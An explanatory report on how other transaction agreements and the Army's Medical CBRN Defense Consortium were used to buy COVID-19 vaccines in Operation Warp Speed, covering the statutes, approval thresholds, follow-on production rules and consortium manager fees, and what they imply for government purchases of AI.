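# Other transaction agreements and consortium contracting in Operation Warp Speed, and their use for AI

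## What Operation Warp Speed bought and how federal contracting works

Operation Warp Speed was the US government's program to develop, manufacture and distribute COVID-19 vaccines. The government announced it on May 15, 2020, as a partnership between the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and the Department of Defense. The goal was 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021, although developing a vaccine generally takes ten years or more. Officials spent much of the money through other transaction agreements (OTAs), which are legally binding but fall outside the standard rules for federal purchasing. The Defense Department has since used the same kind of agreement to buy AI.

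The first US vaccinations outside clinical trials took place on December 14, 2020. No earlier vaccine had been developed as quickly. But according to *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a review by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), companies had released only 63.7 million doses by January 31, 2021, about a third of the 200 million due by the end of March. The government dropped the name "Operation Warp Speed" on January 20, 2021, but the two departments kept working together.

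### The purchases and the agencies behind them

The program's aims included treatments and tests, but most of the money went to vaccines. The Congressional Research Service's *Operation Warp Speed Contracts for COVID-19 Vaccines and Ancillary Vaccination Materials* (2021) lists six vaccines on order as of March 1, 2021. The table combines that report's dose counts with the agreement types given in GAO's *COVID-19 Contracting* (2021), an audit of pandemic spending. In the fourth column, "procurement contract" means an ordinary federal purchase contract.

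| Maker | Type of vaccine | Doses on order | Agreement for the doses | Emergency authorization by March 1, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer/BioNTech | mRNA | 300 million | OTA for the first 100 million, procurement contracts for the rest | Yes |
| Moderna | mRNA | 300 million | Procurement contracts | Yes |
| AstraZeneca/Oxford | Viral vector | 300 million | OTA | No |
| Johnson & Johnson (Janssen) | Viral vector | 100 million | OTA | Yes |
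| Novavax | Protein | 100 million | OTA | No |
| Sanofi/GSK | Protein | 100 million | OTA | No |

The orders add up to 1.2 billion doses. The three authorized vaccines alone would have covered 400 million people, more than the US population. Officials bought "at risk," paying for manufacturing while trials were still running and knowing that some candidates might never prove safe or effective. A seventh HHS-funded candidate failed early, and Merck and its partner IAVI gave it up in January 2021. Smaller awards went to makers of needles, syringes and vials. Corning received $204 million to expand its capacity by 164 million glass vials a year. Several of the agreements are public in HHS's *Operation Warp Speed FOIA Records*, released under the Freedom of Information Act.

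HHS brought the medical expertise. Its Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) pays companies to develop vaccines and drugs for public health emergencies, and it funded development work at Moderna, Janssen and Sanofi. BARDA is part of a larger HHS office for emergency preparedness, which has its own power to sign OTAs.

Senior HHS officials told GAO that the department had too few purchasing staff, and too little expertise, to handle the pandemic. The HHS preparedness office's authority to sign OTAs also stopped at advanced research and development, while the Defense Department's extended to production. Army Contracting Command, the Army's purchasing organization, therefore awarded five of the seven vaccine OTAs. HHS awarded the other two. One was a 2017 agreement with Janssen, which officials modified to cover COVID-19. The other was with AstraZeneca, and the Army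 replaced it with its own agreement in October 2020.

### Contracts, grants and other transactions

A federal agency can pay for outside work under several legal forms. With a procurement contract, it buys goods or services for the government's direct benefit. With a grant, it funds a public purpose, such as university research, rather than buying a product for itself. A cooperative agreement also provides funding, but the agency takes part in the work. Evans (2023), in *Other Transaction Authority Agreements*, defines an OTA as a transaction "other than" those three.

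OTAs therefore cover quite different deals. Defense Department regulations treat research OTAs as financial assistance, which makes them similar to grants. Prototype OTAs, which the department uses to develop or demonstrate something new, are purchases. Training material from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA, 2026) groups them with procurement contracts as ways to acquire goods and services for the government. The Army's vaccine agreements were prototype OTAs, so the government was legally a buyer.

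Any agency may sign a procurement contract, but needs specific permission from Congress to sign an OTA. Procurement contracts come under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which sets standard rules for competition, cost accounting, intellectual property and audits. Under an OTA, the agency and the company start from what GAO calls a "blank sheet of paper" and negotiate the terms.

For many companies, the main attraction of OTAs is avoiding federal accounting rules. Large procurement contracts can require a company to follow the federal Cost Accounting Standards, and a firm that sells mostly to private customers may have to build a separate accounting system just for its government work. *Department of Defense Use of Other Transaction Authority* (Schwartz and Peters, 2019), a study for Congress, lists those standards among the laws that do not apply to OTAs, along with the Truth in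 Negotiations Act, which requires contractors on large negotiated deals to disclose and certify their costs.

Companies also worry about patents. The Bayh-Dole Act sets the standard terms for inventions made in federally funded work and gives the government certain rights in them. The act does not apply to OTAs, so the parties can negotiate their own patent terms. This matters to companies whose value lies mainly in what they know, and GAO has found that some firms avoid federal work partly because they fear losing intellectual property.

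Oversight is also weaker. The ordinary statutes on contract audits and disputes do not apply, and a losing bidder has fewer places to challenge the award. But OTAs that pay out more than $5 million must generally include a clause that lets GAO examine the records, although Schwartz and Peters note that this right has limits. Trade secrets law still applies, as do parts of the Freedom of Information Act and the Anti-Deficiency Act, which bars officials from committing money that Congress has not provided. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) also lists procurement ethics and national security rules.

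Officials may also write any of the missing clauses back in. The Army did so in the early 2000s for Future Combat Systems, a plan to link new vehicles and weapons through one network. Reviewers at the Institute for Defense Analyses found in 2004 that many clauses in that OTA mirrored the FAR. An OTA can therefore closely resemble the contract it replaced, and only the text of the agreement shows how far the two sides departed from the FAR.

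The rules that an OTA leaves out exist mainly to protect taxpayers, and the Defense Department often returns to them. GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) reviewed 18 weapons programs that had used prototype OTAs and found that ten planned to switch to standard contracts for production. Officials said that standard contracts let them see a company's costs more clearly and made overpayment less likely.

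Buying under the FAR can also be quick. *Expanding Other Transaction Authority* (Kwastel and Murphy, 2026), a paper from the nonprofit research organization MITRE, argues for wider use of OTAs but notes that the FAR has long had simplified procedures for buying commercial products quickly. The rules are also changing. The Defense Department, which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025, put 31 revisions into effect on February 1, 2026, according to *U.S. Department of War Memo*, a summary by the consulting firm HKA. Formal rulemaking was to follow through the year. Under the department's *Class Deviation* (2026), its contracting officers have used a rewritten chapter on negotiated contracts since March 16. Comparing an OTA with "normal" procurement today therefore means comparing it with different rules from those of 2020.

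### From NASA to the Army

The phrase "other transactions" comes from the act that created NASA, which Congress passed in July 1958 in response to the Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik the previous October. Lawmakers wanted the new agency to move quickly, so they let it enter into "such contracts, leases, cooperative agreements, or other transactions as may be necessary", ending the list with a catch-all.

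Congress gave a version of the power to DARPA in 1989, at first temporarily and only for research. Over the following decades, it extended the power to the whole Defense Department, and from research to prototypes and then to production. Congress made the prototype authority permanent in 2015, according to GAO. Knudson, Soloway and Wroble (2021) link the recent growth in agencies' use of OTAs to the expansion of the authority in the defense act passed in 2015.

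In a 1998 report, lawmakers wrote that the Defense Department should use other transaction authority only in exceptional cases, where a normal contract or grant would not give it enough access to affordable technology. They grew more wary when the Army used an OTA for Future Combat Systems. Senator John McCain objected that the Army was exempting an enormous program from laws that Congress had passed after earlier scandals, and Congress then barred the Army from using an OTA for it. But in the defense act for fiscal 2018, Congress told the Secretary of Defense to establish a preference for other transactions in science, technology and prototyping programs, where the secretary judged them appropriate.

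Defense Department obligations on prototype and production OTAs rose from $1.8 billion in fiscal 2016 to nearly $17 billion in fiscal 2021, adjusted for inflation, and to over $18 billion in fiscal 2024. In March 2025 the Secretary of Defense made OTAs the default for programs on the department's software acquisition pathway, and an executive order in April 2025 set a general preference for them in defense purchasing. The statutes have changed less than the policy and, as Kwastel and Murphy point out, still tie the department's OTAs to research, prototypes and the production that follows a successful prototype.

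So when Warp Speed began, the Army already had a legal tool and officials who knew how to use it. Applying that tool to vaccines required a broad interpretation. HHS's 2020 fact sheet *Explaining Operation Warp Speed* described the roughly 100 million doses expected from Sanofi and GSK as the result of a "demonstration project". The government would own the doses and, if regulators authorized the vaccine, give them to the public.

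### How much of the money went through OTAs

By March 2021 the Defense Department, HHS and the Department of Homeland Security had obligated at least $12.5 billion on OTAs in response to COVID-19. Obligated money is legally committed but not necessarily paid yet. The seven vaccine agreements accounted for $8.9 billion, and the other $3.6 billion went to such things as test kits, an antibody treatment and airport screening. Of the $12.5 billion, $7.2 billion passed through one company that manages consortia, which are standing groups of potential suppliers.

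The true total is higher. GAO added $1.6 billion that agencies had recorded incorrectly. It left out about $520 million that the National Institutes of Health said it had obligated, because auditors had not checked the figure.

OTAs made up 23% of the three agencies' COVID-19 obligations, compared with 2% of all their obligations in fiscal 2019. The percentages are not strictly comparable because the first covers only emergency spending and the second a full year of ordinary business, but the gap is far too wide to result from how the spending was counted. Officials under pressure used OTAs much more readily than they did in normal times.

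Still, the seven OTAs accounted for only 43% of the $20.5 billion that HHS and the Defense Department had obligated for developing and manufacturing vaccines. Moderna alone received $5.3 billion through procurement contracts. Agencies used OTAs mainly in the early months, obligating most of the OTA money in July 2020, when no vaccine had finished its trials. From November they used OTAs less, partly because they were buying additional doses through procurement contracts.

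### The question for AI

The government bought Moderna's vaccine, one of the first two authorized, without an OTA. In the contract, which HHS later released, Moderna agreed to deliver 100 million doses at a firm fixed price. This purchase is the main reason to be cautious about crediting the OTA with the speed of the vaccines.

Many of the steps that saved time would have been possible under any form of contract. Companies combined trial phases or ran them at the same time, and some did animal studies during human trials instead of before them. Some relied on data from earlier vaccines that used the same technology. Officials used the Defense Production Act to put priority ratings on 18 supply contracts, so that suppliers had to serve vaccine makers first. The Army Corps of Engineers oversaw construction at vaccine plants, and the State Department helped speed up visas for foreign technicians.

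The wider record of OTAs is also inconclusive. The Defense Department does not systematically count the prototype OTAs that led to standard production contracts, so it cannot tell how often these agreements produce equipment that troops can use. Department officials told GAO that a well-written OTA cannot make up for a badly planned acquisition.

Warp Speed was fairly easy to plan in the sense that everyone knew what a dose was, the Food and Drug Administration would decide whether it worked, and Congress had provided the money. An agency that wants access to AI models, computing power or research on AI safety can often use the same form of agreement, but it may have no comparable budget, deadline or test of success. The value of these agreements for AI therefore depends partly on how much of Warp Speed's pace came from the contract form rather than from money, urgency and a clear product.

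## Who may use an other transaction, and for what

Before signing an OTA, an official must confirm that Congress has given the agency the power to do so. At the Defense Department, the official must also check whether the project is a prototype, whether the right kinds of organization are taking part, who has to approve the cost, and whether production can follow without a new competition. The vaccine agreements had to pass these checks under the law as it stood in 2020, which Congress has amended every year since, mostly to make OTAs easier to use.

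### Which agencies have the power

Congress grants other transaction authority one agency at a time, on different terms. The table compares the three departments that used OTAs against COVID-19, based on GAO's description of their powers in 2021.

| Agency | What it may use OTAs for | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Department | Research, prototypes and follow-on production | Prototypes must serve the department's own needs and meet one of four conditions |
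| HHS preparedness office (BARDA's parent) | Advanced research and development on vaccines, treatments and similar products | No production; above $100 million, a senior HHS finance official must find in writing that an OTA is essential to the project's success |
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | Certain programs, such as research on heart, lung and blood diseases | No general power across its 27 institutes and centers |
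| Homeland Security: the Transportation Security Administration and the office for countering weapons of mass destruction | Carrying out their own missions | Unrestricted |
| Homeland Security: other offices | Research and prototypes | Congress has to renew the power |

Only the Defense Department's power covers a product from early research to mass production. Homeland Security's general power can also lapse. According to amendment notes reproduced by CustomsMobile, a 2022 law moved its end date from September 30, 2017, to September 30, 2024. An official there has to check that a later law has kept it in force.

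Three other agencies matter for AI. The Energy Policy Act of 2005 gave the Department of Energy, whose national laboratories run some of the government's largest computers, other transaction authority for research, development and demonstration projects. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 let the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, use other transactions in its new technology directorate. The same act gave the Commerce Department authority to use them for its semiconductor programs, which it runs partly through its standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Energy Department's and NSF's authorities suit research better than large purchases of AI services. To use the semiconductor authority for AI, NIST would have to connect the work to chips or rely on a different statute.

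The Defense Department's powers come from three sections of title 10 of the federal code. Section 4021 covers research, section 4022 covers prototypes and the production that follows them, and section 4023 covers purchases for experiments. These were sections 2371, 2371b and 2373 until January 2022, and the Army signed the vaccine agreements under those numbers. Section 4021, as published by govinfo, also exempts certain information from Freedom of Information Act requests for five years.

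Most of the money depends on section 4022 of the U.S. Code, *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*. The section gives this authority to the directors of DARPA and the Defense Innovation Unit (which buys commercial technology for the military), the heads of the Army, Navy and Air Force departments, and anyone else the Secretary of Defense designates.

The project must also be "directly relevant" to the department's work, which in 2020 meant improving the effectiveness of "military personnel" or of the equipment that supports them. A vaccine that kept soldiers healthy could meet this test, and the wording did not require soldiers to be the only or main users. In 2022 Congress changed the phrase to "personnel of the Department of Defense," which includes civilian staff. An AI tool for the department's office workers can now qualify even if it has no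 connection to combat.

### What counts as a prototype

Congress did not define "prototype" when it made the authority permanent in 2015, so the Defense Department wrote its own definition. Its November 2018 guide, GAO notes, defined the term to include a proof of concept, a model and a "novel application of commercial technologies for defense purposes." That guide was in force when the Army ordered vaccines.

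In December 2022 Congress put a similar list into the statute. A prototype project now includes one that addresses any of the following, or a combination of them:

- a proof of concept, a model or a process, including a business process
- reverse engineering to replace parts that are no longer available
- a pilot or novel application of commercial technology for defense purposes
- agile development, in which programmers release software in small, frequent steps
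- the creation, design, development or demonstration of operational utility, meaning usefulness in real work

Because the list begins with "includes," other kinds of project may qualify too.

A prototype is usually one trial copy or a handful, but the vaccine agreements covered 100 million doses or more. HHS's phrase "demonstration project" suggests how officials justified treating them as prototype agreements. A company would demonstrate that it could make a new vaccine at scale, and the doses would be the result. This reasoning had a real basis. No regulator had authorized an mRNA vaccine before December 2020, so nobody had shown that a factory could make one in the quantities the country needed.

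Section 4022 also sets no limit on how many copies a prototype project may produce. This helps the Army's case, because Congress did write such a limit into section 4023. Before its latest amendment, the text of section 4023 applied ordinary purchasing rules once the department bought more than it needed for experiments, evaluation or safety, or to keep some working capability afterward.

But the argument could cover almost any first large order. If making something in bulk for the first time counts as a demonstration, a company can deliver its whole production run as a prototype. The separate rules for production, which require a prototype project that was awarded competitively and completed, would then rarely apply.

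AI raises a milder form of the same problem. A trial of a commercial language model on military logistics fits the phrase "pilot or novel application" well. Daily use by thousands of employees for ordinary writing and research fits less well, because the company already sells the model to other customers for that purpose.

### The four conditions, with Pfizer as a test

A prototype OTA must also meet at least one of four conditions:

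- A nontraditional defense contractor or a nonprofit research institution takes part "to a significant extent."
- All the significant participants outside the government are small businesses or nontraditional defense contractors.
- Sources other than the federal government pay at least a third of the project's total cost.
- The agency's senior procurement executive, the official in charge of its purchasing, finds in writing that exceptional circumstances justify using an OTA.

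Even a drug company as large as Pfizer can be "nontraditional," because the statutory definition concerns accounting rather than size. Greenberg Traurig's *A Comprehensive Review Of The Fiscal Year 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* sets out the definition. A company qualifies if, for at least a year before the department asks for offers, it has not worked on any defense contract or subcontract under the full federal Cost Accounting Standards. Sales of commercial products are generally exempt from those standards, so a drug company could sell the military ordinary medicines for decades and still be nontraditional.

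GAO's 2025 review classifies both AstraZeneca and Microsoft as nontraditional defense contractors. Pfizer would probably have qualified too, provided it had done no fully covered defense work in the preceding year. Its partner BioNTech could also have met the first condition, since it had a significant role in the project, having helped to develop the vaccine. If Pfizer and BioNTech were both nontraditional, the agreement would have met the second condition as well.

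Sharing the cost would have been harder. To cover a third of the total, outside sources must contribute one dollar for every two from the government, so $1 billion in federal money would require $500 million from them. Money that a company spent before the agreement took effect generally does not count. The statute allows spending after negotiations began to count only if the responsible official finds in writing that the company spent the money in anticipation of the agreement and that doing so was appropriate. Most of Pfizer's earlier spending on its vaccine would therefore not have counted.

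To make a finding of exceptional circumstances, the executive has to find that an OTA allows a business arrangement that would not be "feasible or appropriate" under a contract, or that it would bring in new suppliers in a way that a contract could not. The statute does not mention urgency, so the pandemic would not have been enough by itself. The finding would have been harder to justify for Pfizer because Moderna was selling the government a similar vaccine under an ordinary contract, though Pfizer could have replied that it would not accept the same terms.

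Participation by a nontraditional contractor was therefore the easiest condition to meet, and it requires very little. Section 4022 does not define the "significant extent" to which the contractor must participate. According to GAO, the Defense Department also has no combined data on how much of the work under its OTAs goes to nontraditional contractors, so the department cannot show how well the condition brings in new suppliers. But the condition applies to each project separately, so a company cannot meet it by joining a consortium in which some other member is nontraditional.

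More companies will count as nontraditional under the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which President Trump signed on December 18, 2025. The act ordered officials to raise the threshold for full accounting coverage from $50 million to $100 million by June 2026, so fewer contracts will require full coverage. AI developers that sell mainly to private customers will usually qualify easily. Nonprofit research groups can also satisfy the first condition, because Congress added them in 2017.

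### Who approves, and when Congress hears

Larger agreements need approval from more senior officials. These are the thresholds in the current U.S. Code, and the amounts include the cost of any options to buy more.

| Expected cost to the department | Who approves in writing | What the official must find | Notice to defense committees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype, up to $100 million | No special approval under the statute | Nothing further | None |
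| Prototype, over $100 million and up to $500 million | Head of the contracting activity, who runs a major buying organization | The project meets one of the four conditions, and an OTA is essential to its success | None |
| Prototype, over $500 million | Senior procurement executive | The project meets one of the four conditions, and an OTA is essential to critical national security objectives | At least 30 days beforehand |
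| Follow-on production, over $100 million | A military department's acquisition chief or one of two under secretaries of defense | The prototype met its condition, the follow-on award meets the production rules, and the award is essential to critical national security objectives | At the time of the award |

The directors of DARPA, the Defense Innovation Unit and the Missile Defense Agency can give any of these approvals. For prototypes, the approving official may not delegate the decision.

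In 2017, Congress doubled the two approval thresholds for prototype agreements, from $50 million and $250 million to $100 million and $500 million. In 2020, a senior procurement executive had to approve agreements between the two thresholds, and an under secretary of defense had to approve anything above $500 million. Congress moved both decisions to lower-level officials in December 2024 but kept the amounts and the 30-day notice for the largest agreements.

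Under those limits, the largest vaccine agreements would normally have needed an under secretary's personal approval and a month's notice to Congress, because the five companies that received vaccine money through the Army's consortium got between $450 million and $2 billion each.

The CARES Act, the $2 trillion relief law of March 27, 2020, relaxed these rules for Defense Department transactions related to the COVID-19 emergency. Under Section 13006, the officials who normally had to approve large prototype OTAs personally could delegate the decision to anyone the Secretary of Defense specified. The department could also notify Congress of agreements above $500 million "as soon as is practicable" after the work began, instead of in advance.

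Section 3301 similarly let HHS's preparedness office sign research and development OTAs above $100 million during a public health emergency without the usual written finding from the department's finance chief. GAO notes that the CARES Act gave NIH and Homeland Security no extra flexibility on OTAs.

Both changes concerned approvals and notices. The Army still had to show that it was buying a prototype and that the project met one of the four conditions, and HHS still could not use its OTAs for production.

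Neither change helps an agency buying AI today. Section 13006 has no end date, but it covers only transactions related to the COVID-19 national emergency, which ended on April 10, 2023. Section 3301 depended on the public health emergency, which ended on May 11, 2023. The HHS exception could apply again in another public health emergency, but the Defense Department would need a new law because section 13006 is limited to COVID-19.

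### When production can follow

The department can follow a prototype project with a production award, without a new competition, if it used competitive procedures to choose the participants and they "successfully completed" the project. The production award can be another OTA or an ordinary procurement contract.

The department has to hold a competition for the prototype itself only "to the maximum extent practicable." An official in a hurry can therefore legally sign a prototype OTA with a single company without holding one, but then loses the shortcut to production. Skipping the competition saves time at the start and may cause a longer delay later, when the department wants to buy in quantity.

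Congress has loosened the production rules several times since the vaccine agreements:

- Since 2022, the department can make a follow-on award even if it did not mention one when it asked for proposals.
- In 2023, Congress made clear that a production award does not have to meet one of the four conditions again.
- In 2024, it allowed several separate follow-on awards from one prototype, and defined follow-on production to include work that will "sustain, or otherwise implement" the results for continued or wider use.

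Under the 2024 definition, expanding an AI system from 500 test users to 50,000 could count as follow-on production, even though software isn't manufactured in the usual sense.

When one company in a consortium completes its project, the department can order production from that company even if the consortium's other projects are unfinished or have failed.

The weak point is that section 4022 lets the department decide what counts as success and sets no standard for that decision. Microsoft's augmented-reality headset for soldiers shows the risk. The Army gave the company a ten-year production OTA worth up to $21.9 billion, but hardware and software problems then delayed the program. According to GAO, the Army cut the program back and in 2025 was planning a new competition to design another version.

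An AI company may replace its model before the trial ends, in which case the department would be applying the old model's result to the new one.

Large production awards remain fairly rare. Between fiscal 2021 and 2024, the department obligated $62.9 billion on prototype and production OTAs, of which $56.3 billion went to prototypes. The 50 largest production agreements made up about 84% of the production total.

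### What has changed since 2025

The April 2025 executive order favoring OTAs did not change any of these tests. It affects the choice between forms of agreement only when more than one is legal.

Congress usually changes the rules through the annual defense authorization act. During drafting of the fiscal 2026 act, the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a new power to award follow-on production directly. The final act left the approval thresholds in section 4022 unchanged. Its only amendment to the section corrected the spelling of "Under Secretary," according to PolicyRisk's *Authority of the Department of Defense to Carry Out Certain Prototype Projects*, a copy of the statute updated in September 2026.

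The act made larger changes to the alternatives. One is the commercial solutions opening, in which the department describes a problem and companies propose products that could solve it. According to Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, the department may now make follow-on production awards without new competition for any commercial product or service it chose competitively through such an opening. Previously, only "innovative" ones qualified. The department must still justify these awards. Nextgov's *NDAA* (2026) notes that awards under this procedure can be OTAs. An AI company could win a competition with a product it already sells and then receive a much larger order.

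The act also broadened section 4023, which covers experimental purchases. That section had listed categories such as medical, energy and telecommunications supplies, but not software. According to GovWin's *Acquisition Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* (2026), the amendment extends the power to experimentation and prototyping and removes some of the narrower limits on its use.

Other changes make OTAs less necessary. Under ordinary defense contracts, nontraditional contractors are now exempt from the main law on certified cost data, the federal cost principles and several rules on accounting systems. The department can waive the exemption for a particular product. Greenberg Traurig notes that, for contracts that reimburse a company's costs, it is unclear what standard auditors will use once the cost principles no longer apply.

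The act also authorizes "consumption-based solutions," services that the department pays for by measured use at fixed unit prices. Developers commonly sell access to AI models this way. The supplier has to notify the contracting officer when charges reach 75% and then 90% of the money available. An ordinary contract may now suit the purchase of access to a commercial model as well as an OTA would.

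Section 4022 also includes a pilot program for prototypes of new construction methods and technology at military sites, but it is too small for most data centers. Apart from repairs, it allows two new projects a year and $300 million in total. The program ends on September 30, 2030.

The next round of changes was still before Congress in early December 2026. The two bills are H.R. 8800 in the House and S. 4784 in the Senate (Congressional Research Service, *FY2027 NDAA*, 2026). The House passed its version in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026).

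The House and Senate want different things from OTAs. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a summary of the chairman's draft, describes a provision that would let officials structure payments based mainly on a prototype's performance, speed of delivery and fit with the department's needs. Companies could still agree to share costs. Another section would set rules for the interest that consortium managers earn on advance payments. A separate committee document includes a proposal on other transaction authority for the Energy Department's national security programs.

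*Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) compares the House and Senate bills. The House bill would let the executives in charge of groups of weapons programs move up to 10% of their research and testing budgets into procurement, so that a successful prototype would not have to wait for production money. The Senate bill would require public reporting of OTAs on the same terms as other contracts. It would also restrict travel funds until the Secretary of Defense reports on progress in making OTAs and commercial solutions openings the default for software.

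## Routing an award through a consortium

An official with the authority to use a prototype OTA can sign it directly with a company or award it through a consortium, whose members compete for OTA projects in one field. Operation Warp Speed used both routes. According to GAO's 2021 audit, the Army signed one of its five vaccine OTAs directly and awarded the other four through a consortium, along with an agreement with Regeneron for an antibody treatment.

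### The 2016 base agreement

The group was the Medical CBRN Defense Consortium, whose members develop drugs, vaccines and tests against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. U.S. Army Contracting Command (2016) signed a base agreement with it on April 8, 2016, four years before the pandemic. A base agreement is an OTA whose general terms apply to every project the government later awards under it. This one runs for 20 years, and the Army estimated that its projects would cost no more than $10 billion in total.

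Advanced Technology International (ATI), a nonprofit in Summerville, South Carolina, signed for the consortium. As its management firm, ATI circulates the Army's requests, handles the paperwork and passes money to members, but does no research or manufacturing. A committee of members supervises ATI, and the consortium can replace it.

The agreement had a $10 billion ceiling meant to last until 2036, but the government owes only what it commits to individual projects. When the pandemic began, the Army already had a consortium manager, members and agreed terms, so it could add each vaccine as a new project. By the agreement's 85th modification, its total value had reached $7.89 billion, or 79% of the ceiling.

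The vaccine orders were far larger than the Army had planned for in 2016, when one goal was the ability to develop up to 300,000 doses within 60 days. Each of the vaccine agreements covered 100 million doses or more. But the Army could also use its military research agreement for "other related Government needs as they arise," and other agencies could take part through a memorandum. That gave officials latitude to use it for a program they shared with HHS.

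### From request to project

The base agreement sets out who does what at each stage.

| Stage | The Army | ATI |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Writes a request for prototype proposals, with deadlines and selection criteria | Sends the request to members |
| White papers (optional) | Reads each company's short outline and advises whether to submit a full proposal | Collects the outlines |
| Proposals | Judges them on technical merit and chooses the winners | Checks that they are complete and in the right format |
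| Price | Decides whether the negotiated cost is fair and reasonable | Assesses the cost estimates and reports to the Army |
| Direction | Sends ATI a technical direction letter and adds money to the base agreement | Reviews and signs the funding change |
| Project agreement | Takes no part in the signing | Signs with the winning company |
| Work | Names an officer to supervise the technical side | Tracks milestones, requests money from the Army and pays the company |

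When the Army asks for white papers, only consortium members that submit one can make a full proposal. The Army's advice on a white paper is not binding, so a member can still make a full proposal even if officials recommend against it.

Officials can also put good proposals that they cannot yet afford into an electronic "basket" for up to 36 months after the request closes. If money becomes available in that time, the Army can fund all or part of a proposal without issuing a new request, and the company can update its offer.

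The Army makes all the main decisions, but ATI's cost assessment can affect the Army's decision on whether costs are reasonable. In a 2020 project on wearable devices, ATI compared the labor rates in each proposal with market rates and judged the proposals an adequate basis for an award. An Army officer reviewed that work and then found the costs fair and reasonable. The officer told GAO that his office had limited contracting capacity, and GAO warned that such arrangements can give a firm undue influence over government decisions.

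Once the work begins, the company's agreement is with ATI rather than with the Army. The Army's technical officer can shift effort from one task to another but cannot add work or change the price or schedule. The company may act on a change from anyone else only if ATI's contract representative directs it to in writing.

### One project, from request to letter

U.S. Army Contracting Command's *Technical Direction Letter for Medical CRBN Defense Consortium (MCDC)* (2020) shows the procedure at work on a fairly small award. Partner Therapeutics makes Leukine, a drug that regulators had already approved for other conditions. The company proposed to test an inhaled version on COVID-19 patients with respiratory failure. The dates in the letter give the sequence:

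- **May 4, 2020:** The Army issued its request for proposals.
- **July 2:** It asked for an updated proposal.
- **July 8:** It received the update, with a rough estimate of the cost.
- **July 13:** It made an undefinitized award, which lets work begin before the two sides have settled the price or other terms.
- **August 7:** It finished analyzing the cost.
- **August 13:** It directed ATI to sign a final agreement with the company.

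Work could therefore start 70 days after the request, and the Army settled the terms a month later. The company would receive a fixed price of $34,977,402 for a year's work, including two trials with up to 520 patients in all. The 28 payment milestones included results, such as treating the 100th patient in a trial, and routine monthly reports. Officials removed ATI's administrative cost from the public copy.

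The letter also shows how little detail the Army could give when documenting that an award met the legal tests. On the participation requirement, officials wrote that the company was a small business, a nontraditional defense contractor or a nonprofit research institution, without specifying which, and that its contribution was significant. They called the work a prototype because the trials would test whether the drug was feasible for a use outside its existing approval.

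The Army recorded that it had awarded the project competitively, which kept open the shortcut to follow-on production. It expected to need 100,000 to 500,000 units or courses of treatment. The company could qualify by meeting the project's main technical goals or its success metrics, or by achieving "particularly favorable or unexpected results" that justified production. The last option left officials wide discretion.

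### Who can join and who can bid

Large and small companies, universities and nonprofits can join the medical consortium, whether or not they usually work for the military. It had 307 members in the first half of 2022.

Each project must still meet the statutory conditions for prototypes. Unlike the statute, the 2016 agreement gives examples of what counts as "significant" participation by a nontraditional contractor, such as supplying an important new technology, doing a large share of the work, or materially reducing the cost or time needed.

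Joining a consortium is usually cheap. In a 2022 review of 12 OTAs with consortia, GAO found that most of the consortia charged annual dues of $500 or less. Some offered free trials, or lower dues for nonprofits and small firms. Costs are higher for companies that join several consortia to avoid missing opportunities. One company had joined 20 and was paying about $30,000 a year.

The rules for outsiders vary. Under the medical consortium's procedure, ATI sends requests to members, who submit the proposals. For the wearable devices, the Army accepted proposals from anyone, but a winner from outside the consortium had to join before receiving an award. The second approach is better for competition because a company pays nothing until it knows it has won.

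### What ATI received

The Army reimburses ATI's costs and normally adds a fixed fee. To fund ATI during the year, the two sides agree on a percentage to add to each project, then correct it later. For example, if they chose 2% and the year's projects came to $100 million, ATI would collect $2 million. If its costs and fee were only $1.7 million, the Army would recover the other $300,000 through a lower percentage the following year.

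ATI waived its fixed fee on all COVID-19 awards. GAO found that the firm received about 0.12%, or roughly $8.6 million, of the $7.2 billion that passed through it. Nearly all the rest went to five drug companies, although the federal spending database listed ATI as the recipient.

ATI's percentage was much higher for the wearable devices. In August and September 2020, another Army office awarded $19.2 million to seven organizations, including Fitbit and the University of California, San Francisco, through the Medical Technology Enterprise Consortium, which ATI also manages. Separately from the $19.2 million, ATI received about $885,000 for its costs, equal to 4.6% of the awards. At the vaccine rate, it would have received about $23,000.

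The difference comes mainly from the size of the awards. ATI's costs averaged about $126,000 for each wearables award and about $1.7 million for each of the five large pandemic awards, if those five account for nearly all of the $8.6 million. A large award therefore cost about 14 times as much to manage but was around 500 times as big, so the 0.12% figure is a poor guide to what a consortium would cost for a series of small research projects.

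Rates elsewhere support this. Across the 12 OTAs in its 2022 review, GAO found that managers received between 0.7% and 21.3% of the total money, which included their own pay. Calculated the same way, ATI's wearables rate was 4.4%. The six OTAs worth $250 million or more had rates of 3.9% or less, while two of the smaller ones had rates of around 20%. The Defense Department spent at least $332 million on consortium managers from fiscal 2019 through 2021.

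Some consortium managers receive a fixed percentage of the money awarded, so they earn more when projects cost more. Officials on two OTAs gave this as a reason not to let the manager analyze costs. Other managers receive a percentage that falls as spending rises, or a flat annual price. ATI's arrangement with the medical consortium avoids the worst of this incentive problem because the Army eventually pays for actual costs, but it gives ATI little reward for being efficient.

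### Consortium or direct award

In a direct OTA, the government signs with the company itself and has no consortium manager to pay. For example, BARDA and the drug company Genentech were the only parties to their agreement (BARDA 2018). They had to agree on all the terms themselves, whereas a consortium's members start from a base agreement.

Those ready-made terms were the main advantage for the vaccines. Defense officials told GAO that the terms shortened negotiations, and the medical consortium's five large pandemic awards took 45 days on average. ATI's staff also did work that the Army would otherwise have had to do.

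Consortia can also attract more bidders. Space Force officials received 20 proposals for one project, whereas seven companies had usually bid before. Officials buying low-light cameras wanted every design to use a common interface, and found that companies could share information about the interface more easily in a consortium than if the government had negotiated with each one separately.

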